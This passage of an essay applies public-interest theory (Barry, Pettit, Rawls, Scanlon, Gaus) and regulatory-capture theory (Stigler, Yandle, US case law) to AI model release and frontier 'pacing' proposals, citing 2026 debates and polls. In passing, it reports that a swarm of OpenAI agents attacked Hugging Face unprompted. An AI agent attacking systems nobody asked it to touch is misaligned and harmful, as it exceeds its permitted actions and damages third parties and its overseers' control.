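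The reply shows that the phrase need not be empty, but it does not prevent dishonest use. An official can still use the phrase to hide a favour to one company. The reply also does not explain how to weigh one public benefit against another. Dropping the phrase would not remove these difficulties because, as the philosopher Richard Flathman observed, people would face the same problems under another name. Regulators also could not drop it, since many statutes require them to act in the public interest.

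### Interests people have as members of the public

Whether a policy is in someone's interest, in this sense, always depends on the alternative it is compared with. Barry noted that almost any policy looks like a common interest when compared with something dreadful, such as a British nuclear attack on both Russia and the United States. Other comparisons make common interests disappear, because any ordinary policy is less in a person's interest than a one-pound tax on everyone else, paid to him.

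Barry thought both comparisons irrelevant. He proposed, as a first approximation, to compare only policies that treat everyone affected in the same way. His example was a law against assault. A man might do best if he could hit other people and they could not hit him back, as the Spartans could do to their serfs. Barry's rule excludes that option, so the main choice is between allowing everyone to assault others and forbidding everyone from doing so. Since everyone is vulnerable to assault, forbidding it is in everyone's interest.

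Applied to AI, this means comparing a safety review of every developer's models with a review of none. It rules out the policy each developer would like best, in which only its competitors are reviewed. But the meaning of equal treatment is less clear for model release than for assault. Immediate release gives all 100 people the same access to the model but affects them very unequally. If equal treatment means equal access, immediate release remains a relevant alternative. If it means equal effects, only withholding and staged release remain, and staged release is better for everyone.

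In *Political Argument* (1965), Barry defined the public interest as the interests people have in common as members of the public. The same person may want wider roads as a motorist but not as a resident of a particular street. A policy is in the public interest if it serves each person as a member of the public, even if it harms some people in another role.

The table therefore doesn't contain enough information for Barry's verdict. If the ten losers are patients whose treatment stops when criminals use the model to attack a hospital, they lose as members of the public, because anyone may need a hospital. Immediate release is then hard to defend as a public interest. If they are consultants who charged high fees to find flaws that the model now finds cheaply, they lose as sellers of a service. Barry could then say that immediate release serves even them as members of the public, though their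 loss may still be a reason to help them.

Barry also noticed that the public is often an indefinite group. When a legislature forbids assault, nobody knows who the victims would have been, and the same is usually true of rules against dangerous releases. John Dewey defined a public as the people whom the dealings of others indirectly but seriously affect, which would include victims in other countries.

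Held objected that Barry's account left out people's net interests, meaning how a policy affects a person overall, across all her roles. She thought that a person asserting her interests would naturally appeal to her net interests. For example, a consultant who loses her living because of a policy will not be consoled by what she gains from it as a member of the public.

*The Appeal to the Public Interest* partly answers this by considering a long series of policies that each serve everyone as a member of the public. A person with a special interest may lose overall from one of these policies, but the losses will probably fall on different people at different times, so most people come out ahead. The article gives less reason for optimism about a series of policies that each serve only a majority, because the same minority may lose repeatedly.

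Suppose the developer faces the same choice ten times. If it always chooses staged release, everyone ends up with +2. If it always chooses immediate release and a different ten people lose each time, everyone gains 2 nine times and loses 15 once, for a total of +3. But if the same ten people lose every time, each of them ends up with −150 while everyone else ends up with +20. A defender of immediate release therefore has to show that the harms will fall on different people each time and that people can recover from them. This may be hard if criminals keep attacking the same poorly protected hospitals. The article also makes an exception for benefits distributed in proportion to wealth, since these keep favouring the rich, as access to an expensive model could.

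Even if the arithmetic works out, people need a reason to give priority to their interests as members of the public. *Deliberating About the Public Interest* accepts that Barry's definition answers the sceptic but argues that it does not supply this reason. The paper looks for it in the political equality on which deliberative democracy depends. A shareholder in an AI company has one vote per share at its annual meeting, but only one vote in an election, like everyone else. When citizens decide what law will bind them all, their interests as members of the public have a special claim to priority because that is the capacity they share.

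Boot (2024), in *The Public Interest: Clarifying a Legal Concept*, holds that something is in the public interest if it increases people's opportunities to achieve the permissible ends they all share as equal members of the public. He wants to avoid treating the public interest as identical to private interests or as their sum. He is concerned that laws on privacy, whistleblowing and the seizure of property allow exceptions in the public interest without defining it, which leaves much to the individual judge. The word "permissible" matters for AI because a model that finds software flaws also increases the opportunities of thieves, and on Boot's definition those opportunities contribute nothing to the public interest.

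The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit draws on Barry for a different purpose. As a republican in the philosophical sense, he is chiefly concerned with preventing domination, which means living at the mercy of someone else's power. Pettit (2004) argues in *The common good* that a state interferes with its citizens without dominating them if they can force it to track the common good. He says the common good could not plausibly mean their common net interests, so it has to mean the interests they share as members of the public.

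In *A Theory of Freedom* (2001), Pettit identified these interests by what people could openly avow to one another. If citizens discussed what to provide together, nobody could dismiss certain considerations as irrelevant. An interest is common if such considerations support providing for it collectively. One of the 90 could not expect the ten to listen if she argued for immediate release because it benefits her and ruins only them. The ten could say that no one should have to bear a catastrophic loss so that others can have a modest gain sooner, and the 90 would have to take that seriously. Staged release therefore has the better claim, though an avowable consideration isn't always decisive.

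Pettit's requirement resembles Green's demand that a claimant appeal to a good that others acknowledge. It is easier to apply than a calculation of net interests, because people can examine an argument without knowing everyone's gains and losses. But it does not test motives, so a company can offer an excellent public reason for a rule it wants for private reasons.

### Terms that everyone could accept

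Rawls shifted the focus to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which calls it the first virtue of social institutions. On this view, a policy could benefit the public and still be unjust. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that political power is legitimate only when exercised under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal people, can reasonably be expected to endorse. He held that citizens debating these essentials should offer one another public reasons, which do not depend on a particular religion or a complete philosophy of life.

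Rawls applied the requirement to give public reasons mainly to constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice. An ordinary rule about release dates might fall outside it, but a rule about who may expose others to a risk of death probably would not. Safety, health and freedom of inquiry are public reasons, but the belief that God forbids thinking machines and the belief that humanity's destiny is to create its successors are not.

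T. M. Scanlon proposed the related idea that rules should be ones nobody could reasonably reject. Barry later adopted it, as *The Role of Political Argument in Justice as Impartiality* (2015) explains. Scanlon compared individuals' objections instead of adding them up. Immediate release would leave each of the ten 15.2 worse off than staged release would, while staged release would leave each of the 90 at most 1.8 worse off than immediate release would. On these numbers, the ten could reasonably reject immediate release, but the 90 could not reasonably reject staged release. Critics complain that neither Scanlon nor Barry defined "reasonable" precisely, and that what counts as reasonable may differ between cultures. The gap between 15.2 and 1.8 makes this case easy, but if the losses were similar, the judgment would depend more on what "reasonable" means.

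Gaus, whose defence of Green relied on what people would accept on reflection, set a more demanding standard in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011). A rule meets it only if each member of the public, reasoning adequately, has sufficient reason to accept the rule rather than have no rule on the matter. The reasons do not have to be shared, so one person may accept a safety rule on religious grounds and another because it protects her business.

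Whether a rule meets this standard depends largely on what would happen without it. Suppose a rule requires staged release. If the developer would otherwise withhold the model, all 100 people gain from the rule and have reason to accept it. If the developer would otherwise release the model at once, each of the 90 loses 1.8 under the rule, and any of them could refuse it if the numbers were their only reasons. Gaus began from a presumption in favour of liberty, so a failure to agree on the rule appears to favour the developer.

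That conclusion is premature, because members of the public also have moral reasons, and the 90 may accept that they should not profit from a neighbour's ruin. The 10 have no reason to accept a rule that permits immediate release. A developer who appeals to liberty would have to explain why liberty includes imposing a loss of 15 on people who never agreed to it.

### Profit, medicine and cyber defence

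The accounts disagree about whether the developer's profit can be part of the public interest. For Bentham it can, because the owners are members of the community and their pleasure counts as much as anyone's. Profit can even determine which release policy he must favor. In the variant with eleven losers, immediate release produced a total of 13 against 20 for staged release. If immediate release also gave the owners an extra 10, its total would rise to 23, and Bentham would have to accept the ruin of eleven people partly for the sake of the owners' income.

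Rousseau would call the desire for profit a particular will, however many shareholders have it. On Barry's definition, profit serves people as owners rather than as members of the public. Both could still accept that a general rule allowing profits serves everyone, if companies would not otherwise produce useful things. Pettit's requirement leads to the same distinction. A developer cannot expect others to support a release because it will make the owners rich, but it can openly argue that companies need to recover their costs to keep developing medicines. Rawls would also look for this kind of public reason. Gaus is closer to Bentham, because he counts investors as members of the public who may refuse a rule for their own reasons.

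Cheaper medicine has a much stronger claim to be a public interest on every account. Bentham would count the suffering it relieves. Barry could say everyone, including people who are healthy now, has an interest in being able to get treatment. The claim weakens if the medicine reaches only those who can pay for early access, since Rousseau's general will has to favour everyone equally and Boot requires an opportunity to pursue ends that everyone shares.

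Better cyber defence is even closer to Barry's law against assault, because almost everyone depends on banks, hospitals and power supplies that attackers could disable. But the ability to find flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. A developer that cites cyber defence to justify release therefore has to show that release helps defenders more than attackers, or helps them sooner. Staged release fits this argument better than immediate release, because it gives defenders a head start.

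The example assumes that staged release benefits all 100 people, but that may not hold in medicine, where a patient could die because the release was delayed. She would lose as a member of the public, just as the hospital patients do when the release comes too early. Bentham could compare the number of deaths. Under Barry's definition both losses are public, but the definition gives no rule for choosing between them.

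## Telling a public interest from a private or class interest

Green argued that to show a law stands in the way of a right, a claimant has to show that the law serves the special interest of a class and not the general well-being. He considered motive only when someone broke the law. People who suspect that a company supports a rule for private reasons, however, usually attack the company's motives.

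People's motives for proposing a rule are hard to see, and knowing them would do little to show whether the rule serves the public. Suppose a maker of fire doors lobbies for a rule requiring every hotel to install them. The company gets rich, and fewer guests die in fires. The rule would save just as many guests if a disinterested charity had proposed it. A sincere person can also propose a rule that only shuts out competitors. Many of the people who understand AI best work for a developer or invest in one, so if the public ignored everyone with such an interest, it would have few experts to consult.

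### How an industry acquires a rule

George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), claimed that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation and benefits from it. His article has become the standard source for the idea of regulatory capture, although, as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out, he never used that phrase in it. In outline, the mechanism works like this:

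1. The state can compel people, which no company can lawfully do. An industry can use this power to get subsidies, keep out new rivals, hinder substitute products or fix prices.
2. Keeping out rivals is often worth more than money, because new companies would enter the industry and share a subsidy.
3. The gains go to a few companies while the losses spread across the public, so each voter loses too little to find out about the rule and fight it.
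4. Politicians need votes and resources, and the industry can supply both. A politician who refuses ten industries makes ten determined enemies and wins little gratitude from anyone else.
5. The rule therefore passes even though the public loses more than the industry gains.

Stigler's main example was the quota system for oil imports, which cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. Its defenders said the country needed its own oil in case of war. Stigler replied that a tariff would have protected domestic supply more cheaply, because the treasury would have kept the profits that the quotas gave to refiners. His argument did not depend on what anyone at an oil company believed.

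He also tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railway, but 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Across the 48 states, limits for four-wheel trucks were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railroads mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were better. For six-wheel trucks, road quality made no statistically clear difference. Protecting weak roads from heavy trucks is a public interest, so Stigler's figures suggest that public and private interests shaped the same law. He also tested the theory on occupational licences, but conceded that those results were not robust.

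A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first weakness of Stigler's article. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman, a sympathetic reader, softened the claim by accepting that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large companies. Proving a drug safe and effective is expensive, for example, and an established company can afford it far more easily than a small one. The US banking reforms of 2010 made banks safer but also led many smaller banks to close. If Peltzman is right, evidence that a safety rule helps incumbents doesn't show that the public would be better off without it.

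### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), explained why rules of this mixed kind are so common. Yandle was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency for competition and consumer protection. He had expected companies to oppose costly regulation and found that some were afraid of losing it. His example was the laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays:

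1. Baptists support the law because they think Sunday drinking is wrong.
2. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support it because it shuts their legal competitors for a day.
3. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can state in public, and groups that profit from a rule can supply resources for elections.
4. Regulators are content because a simple ban is easy to administer.
5. Both groups then defend the law, which makes it hard to reform.

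The bootleggers' profit is a reason to examine the details of the Sunday liquor law, such as why it closes legal sellers and leaves illegal ones to the police, but it isn't evidence of whether Sunday drinking does harm. Yandle described a pollution rule that required petrochemical plants to cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack. A target for the whole plant would have achieved the same reduction at much lower cost. When a cheaper rule would protect the public equally well, the public reason for having a rule doesn't explain why the more expensive one was chosen.

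In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his own theory crude. It doesn't identify the bootlegger in advance, and in a dispute over AI each side is confident that the other is the bootlegger.

### The line the courts tried to draw

For more than half a century, American judges tried to separate public from class interests as a matter of law. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court upheld a state law that capped what Chicago's grain warehouses could charge. Much of the Midwest's grain had to pass through these warehouses, and the nine firms that controlled them agreed on prices with one another. Chief Justice Morrison Waite reasoned that an owner who devotes his property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control of that use. He described such a business as "affected with a public interest", a phrase he borrowed from a seventeenth-century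 English judge.

Justice Stephen Field objected in dissent that the public has such an interest in almost every business, so the phrase protected nobody. Later judges tried to prove him wrong by sorting businesses one at a time. They classed fire insurance as public, but not theatre tickets or employment agencies, and a principle behind these results is hard to find.

The courts also had a rule against class legislation. In *Barbier v. Connolly* (1885), the Supreme Court said that the Constitution forbade laws that favoured some people and burdened others, but allowed a law of limited scope if it served a public purpose and treated everyone in the same situation alike. The Court therefore upheld a San Francisco ban on operating laundries at night, which was meant to prevent fires.

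*Lochner v. New York* (1905), which gave its name to the period, shows how much depended on the judge. New York had limited bakers to ten hours of work a day and sixty a week. Five justices struck the limit down as an interference with freedom of contract. They did not believe that it protected health, and suspected that many such laws were passed from "other motives". Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting, cited medical evidence that flour dust and heat shortened bakers' lives. The legal historian David Bernstein has since argued that the limit also helped large unionised bakeries against small ones run by immigrants. If Harlan and Bernstein are both right, the law had both Baptists, who wanted to protect health, and bootleggers, who stood to gain from it, so a court could not have identified a single true purpose.

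Courts did sometimes use the old doctrine to strike down the kind of regulation Stigler later described. Oklahoma required a licence to sell ice and let officials refuse one if existing sellers already met the demand. A licensed company sued a newcomer, and in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932) the Supreme Court sided with the newcomer because it considered ice an ordinary business.

Two years later the Court gave up the category. Leo Nebbia, a grocer in Rochester, had sold two quarts of milk and a loaf of bread for 18 cents, New York's minimum price for the milk alone. In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), five justices upheld his conviction. Justice Owen Roberts wrote that there was no closed class of businesses affected with a public interest. A state could regulate any business for the public good as long as the law was not arbitrary or discriminatory. In 1937 the Court also dropped Lochner's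 freedom of contract when it upheld a minimum wage.

The milk law made poor families pay more so that dairy farmers would earn more. Its defenders answered that farmers could not supply safe milk at ruinously low prices. A judge deciding whether the law served a class or the public would have had to determine whether that was true and whether it justified the higher price, and the legislature had already decided both questions. This made the distinction hard for courts to maintain. Nearly every business affects the public and nearly every law helps some people more than others, so the doctrine let unelected judges decide policy questions again. Since *Nebbia*, American courts have mostly left legislatures and voters to make the distinction.

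### Two accusations about AI

Critics say that safety rules protect incumbents. The investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's labels to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He saw the Baptists as people who sincerely feared AI, and the bootleggers as chief executives who would profit if regulation shielded them from start-ups and open-source competitors. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) quotes his later account of meetings in Washington with Biden administration officials. He said the officials expected two or three big companies to work closely with the government and told him not to fund AI start-ups. This is his own account of private meetings, and he said he was partly paraphrasing.

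Developers and defenders of open-weight models have a more specific complaint. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, argues that Anthropic gains when officials grow suspicious of models that anyone can download, because it sells access to closed ones. Anthropic does have this commercial interest, but it doesn't change the fact that a developer cannot recall published weights.

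The opposite accusation is that resistance to rules serves a class interest. Andreessen's firm, which invests in AI companies, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund that by its own account raised $125 million in 2025 for the 2026 elections. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both sides had industry money, though the side that opposes strict state laws had about six times as much from these sources. Election spending shows how much a donor has at stake, but it doesn't show whether the donor's position also serves the public.

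Stigler's mechanism also explains why a good rule might not pass. If a safety rule would cost a few companies a great deal and slightly reduce a risk for everyone else, the companies will fight it and most voters won't notice. Capture may therefore explain why a legislature has passed nothing, just as it may explain why one has passed a licensing law.

The little empirical work on capture in AI policy supports this worry more than Andreessen's. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts and classified the kinds of industry influence they described. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, 10 the capture of academic research and nine the management of information. The experts mainly feared that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense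 of others. The study documents these concerns but doesn't show that industry changed any particular rule.

Documents can come closer to that. In 2023 *Time* magazine obtained papers that OpenAI had sent to European officials about the EU's AI Act. The company had argued that its general-purpose models should not count as high-risk in themselves, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for regulation. The final text of the law included some changes OpenAI had proposed, but the officials may simply have found its arguments convincing.

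### The call to pace the frontier

The hardest case so far began on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly. At the time, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*, his company was believed to be close to what might be the largest stock-market listing ever.

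Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI was now helping to build the next generation of AI, so progress could outrun anyone's ability to control the results. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which nobody had asked them to do. He proposed that:

- every frontier developer give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the same sort of access as employees;
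- developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress;
- democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators at once, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of its rivals. He noted that his earlier support for regulation had already led people to accuse the company of seeking regulatory capture.

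David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and is also a technology investor, told Amodei and Altman to go ahead and slow down. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he argued that their two companies were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He told them to stop pretending that they needed the government to suspend antitrust law so they could form a cartel, or to replace product liability with an approval process. If they did not slow down, he would conclude that the call for a slowdown had been a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season ploy. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

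Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thought Amodei was sincere but objected that the proposals all benefited Anthropic, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He also doubted that the evaluators would be independent. He argued that bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government puts them there, whereas an evaluator paid a fraction of an Anthropic salary would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, added that METR had received money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, though METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

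Supporters of Anthropic replied that Amodei had been warning about these risks for years, according to Hindustan Times. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. Support from competitors is weak evidence of sincerity, because competitors would also welcome a cartel. Amodei's long record of warnings is better evidence, but Karpf had already conceded sincerity.

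The listing does not show what Amodei wanted either. Talk of catastrophe might have advertised the product's power, or it might have lowered the share price. Anthropic had also reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80 percent of which it could not cancel. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* describes this as a powerful incentive against any pause, since the company would have to pay for the computers whether or not it trained models on them.

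One answer to Sacks's question is that a company that slows down alone may lose business to a less careful one, so it can honestly want a rule for everyone that it would not follow by itself. Barry's law against assault has the same structure, since each person gives up hitting others on condition that others do too. Two companies could agree to slow down without a law, as Sacks might reply, but that would be legally risky. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that by 20 September four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI, using the companies' public statements as evidence. The legal obstacle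 was therefore real, although it doesn't follow that the exemption should be broad.

A company faces no such obstacle to slowing down by itself. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and proposed legislation that would let the government block unsafe models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that AI safety experts thought the plan too weak to stop the most dangerous advances, and that Representative Greg Casar wanted a ban. Other critics said the plan would stifle the industry.

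### Judging the rule and not the speaker

Four questions about a rule can be answered without reading anyone's mind.

**Who bears the cost?** The relevant cost to a company is that of doing what the rule requires beyond its existing practices. Karpf's best point is that Amodei wanted the government to mandate practices that Anthropic had already adopted, so most of the new expense would fall on others. This counts against the proposal only a little, because a careful company's habits may be the right standard. Liability matters more, because a rule that protected companies from lawsuits whenever they complied would move the cost of accidents to the victims. According to passages quoted in Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei rejected such protection and wanted federal law to be a floor that states could build on, and a cartel would be unlikely to ask for either.

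The absence of a rule can also harm people. If a released model helps criminals disable a hospital, the patients suffer first. Sacks pointed out that companies face enormous product liability, which would make them bear some of that loss, but no company can fully compensate people for a catastrophe larger than its assets.

**Can newcomers comply?** If a safety evaluation costs $10 million, it takes 2 percent of a year's revenue from a company that earns $500 million a year and two years' revenue from one that earns $5 million. New York's law spares small companies by covering only developers with revenue above $500 million, but a small company could still build a dangerous model. Public money for testing would let the law cover such a company without ruining it. Politics can also favour small companies. Stigler found that the smallest oil refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent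 of their daily needs, while the largest received only 3.8 percent.

Some rules are impossible for a whole group to obey. For example, a law requiring every developer to be able to withdraw a model would ban open release, because developers can't withdraw weights once they have published them. The law's sponsors should have to defend it as a ban on open release.

**Are the criteria public?** A San Francisco ordinance required the consent of city officials to run a laundry in a wooden building. The officials refused about 200 Chinese applicants and approved about 80 non-Chinese applicants. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the Supreme Court held that this was discrimination, although the ordinance didn't mention race. Without published criteria, applicants can discover such favouritism only by comparing results. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that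 the White House previewed its unpublished framework for reviewing AI models to selected companies and mostly left out small and open-source developers. Officials may have to keep test questions secret so that developers can't train models to pass them, but they can still publish what counts as failing.

Publication isn't enough if the criteria are easy to satisfy on paper. Zvi supports audited risk reports but worries that any developer could game them. He notes that Anthropic has already written one safety document for California's law in addition to its own policy.

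**Would the sponsor accept the rule if it fell mainly on itself?** Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which a critic would expect an incumbent to want. How well his plan would protect that advantage depends on details he has left open. His November proposals included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build a more advanced one. If one company is four months ahead of its nearest rival and both must wait 90 days at the same stage, the leader stays four months ahead. If the wait applies only to a model that surpasses every existing one, only the leader waits, and its lead shrinks to one month. Supporting the second version would be better evidence of a leader's public spirit than writing an essay.

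We can likewise ask whether investors who oppose all such rules would still oppose them if their own funds had to insure the public against the harm.

A rule, such as drug approval, can do badly on one of these questions and still be worth having. Often a legislature can fix the problem, for instance by paying for small developers' tests or publishing the criteria, and then see who objects to the fix. People who support the rule for its public benefit, as the Baptists supported Sunday closing, have no reason to object, because the fix keeps that benefit.

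## What counts as general recognition, and how far limits on AI have it

A rule that favours no company can still fail Green's test, because he also required people to recognise that the interest it serves is a public one. Green looked for that recognition first in how people behaved. He had no opinion polls, which are the obvious place to look today.

### Opinion, conduct and law

People can recognise a public interest in three ways. They can state it, to their neighbours or to a pollster. They can imply it by their conduct, for instance by accepting that a company must get a medicine approved before selling it, or an aircraft certified before it carries passengers. Their legislature can also enact it by naming it in a statute as something the law protects.

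Green's text supports counting both opinion and conduct as general recognition, since he looked for awareness of a good in people's "actions and language". In his slavery example, conduct comes first, and what people say then confirms it.

Enacting a law is evidence of general recognition, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. If it were necessary, a person who claims a right against the law would have to show that the law already granted it. It isn't sufficient because some laws serve a class. In section 153, Green discusses how people came to recognise rights that do not depend on citizenship, and he mentions the Roman magistrates who judged disputes between citizens and foreigners. Their decisions presupposed some recognition of such rights and also helped to spread it.

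Section 159 has a good example of an argument from conduct. Green observed that when a man dies working in a dangerous mine, people think someone has done wrong, however willing he was to work there for high wages. They hold somebody responsible for neglected precautions, and they would not allow anyone to work a mine that could not be made safe. Green took this as a sign that society has an interest in each person's life that the person cannot sign away.

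A defender of safety checks on frontier models could argue in the same way:

1. People accept that someone other than the maker must check a medicine or an aircraft before the public relies on it.
2. They accept this because the maker could otherwise expose many people to a grave danger that they cannot detect for themselves.
3. A frontier model could expose people to a danger of that kind.
4. So people's conduct already shows that they recognise the interest that a check on frontier models would protect.

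Anyone who considers the danger speculative will deny the third step. The argument also leaves out people's everyday use of software that no official has examined, which few complain about. If a frontier model is more like a spreadsheet than a medicine, existing practice favours releasing it without a check. People's conduct therefore shows that they recognise an interest in safety from grave hidden dangers, but not whether they think AI models are among those dangers.

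### What Americans tell pollsters

In February 2026, 63% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), which draws on a survey of 5,119 people. Another 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% were not sure.

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported almost the same figure. The AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with a research institute at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September and found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly. Between the two polls, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Amodei called for a slowdown. Most people already held this opinion in February, so it can't simply be a reaction to those events.

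Opinion about regulation in general is similar. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July. Of those surveyed, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. The share who said too little was 65% in the spring, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

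These answers don't show what people want protection from. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in the summer how AI would affect various parts of life over the next ten years, people were most pessimistic about personal privacy, with 69% expecting a negative effect, followed by children's safety online at 61% and jobs at 58%. Someone who wants more regulation may be thinking of their medical records and have no view about the release of frontier models.

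Some answers may not concern a public interest. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry is that self-driving trucks will take people's jobs, including his own. That interest is serious, but on Barry's account part of it is his as a truck driver, not as a member of the public.

Asking what government should do for everyone suits Green's purposes better. In the September poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted it to protect workers. About half considered promoting innovation that important, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China. According to Labow, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans prioritized human control.

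### From "regulate" to "ban"

Support depends on the measure and on what else the pollster mentions. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (July 2026) reports on a survey of 1,690 adults. In it, 89% supported requiring companies to disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and 89% supported requiring independent evaluators to review those systems before deployment. Support fell to 80% for letting the federal government block a system "if it is found to pose a risk".

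Those three items mentioned no drawbacks. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, included arguments against its proposals when it polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. In a question about a formal safety review before release, published in *AI Toplines* (2026), the institute told people that critics thought a review could create red tape, slow innovation and give officials too much control. Even so, 65% supported the review, 19% opposed it and 15% were not sure.

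Excluding people who were unsure, support for the review was 77%, compared with 89% for a similar measure in Verasight's survey. The surveys polled different groups about somewhat different proposals, but the mention of drawbacks probably explains part of the gap. A smaller share, 59%, supported government tests of national-security risks after a warning that the tests could slow American AI and give the government too much influence over private companies.

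A Gallup poll from April and May 2025 shows a similar drop. In it, 97% of adults agreed that AI safety should be subject to rules, but 80% wanted government to keep such rules even if AI then developed more slowly (Longterm Wiki, *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals*, 2026). Most people also still favor limits when a poll mentions competition with China, the drawback that opponents of limits raise most often. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

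People's views of a ban depend heavily on the alternative. AI Policy Institute made its respondents choose between pairs of policies:

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safeguards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Required or voluntary review before release | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Mandatory safeguards or temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |

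The ban would have made it illegal to build any system more powerful than existing ones until further research had proved such systems safe. A campaigner could truthfully report that 63% of voters chose it, and an opponent that only 21% did. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes the same effect for data centres. A ban on building one locally drew 57% support when the alternative was a centre with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when the alternative came with safeguards.

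In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they can show that they can control them. This sounds similar to the ban, but at least 48% of respondents must have agreed with it and still chosen safeguards over the ban (82 + 66 − 100). The two answers can be consistent, because the ban would also have covered systems that are stronger than today's but no smarter than a human. The poll presented the statement without a counterargument or an alternative, so the 82% is poor evidence that people want a ban.

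The same caution applies to the best-known call for such a limit. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a statement signed by scientists and public figures. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform humans at nearly all mental tasks, until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and strong public support. In a survey published the same month, the institute reported that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved it safe (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

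The statement makes public support a condition for lifting the prohibition. Under Green's test, people who want to impose a prohibition also need recognition, at least if they would be defying existing law. The survey suggests that many people would accept a pause, but the choices in the table suggest that many of them would prefer mandatory safeguards if given the option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, reporting a poll in September 2026, concluded that the public wants to slow AI development but not stop it.

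### Other countries and informed citizens

All these figures come from the United States, where people are unusually worried about AI. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) report in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that in June 2025 half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. They also report that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed.

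People who are less concerned about AI may still want rules for it. Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the consultancy KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025, and 70% said that AI needed regulation. This is evidence that people well beyond the United States recognize some public interest in regulating AI. It is much weaker evidence of support for limits on frontier models, since a person can want rules for AI in hiring or advertising and be content to let developers release what they like.

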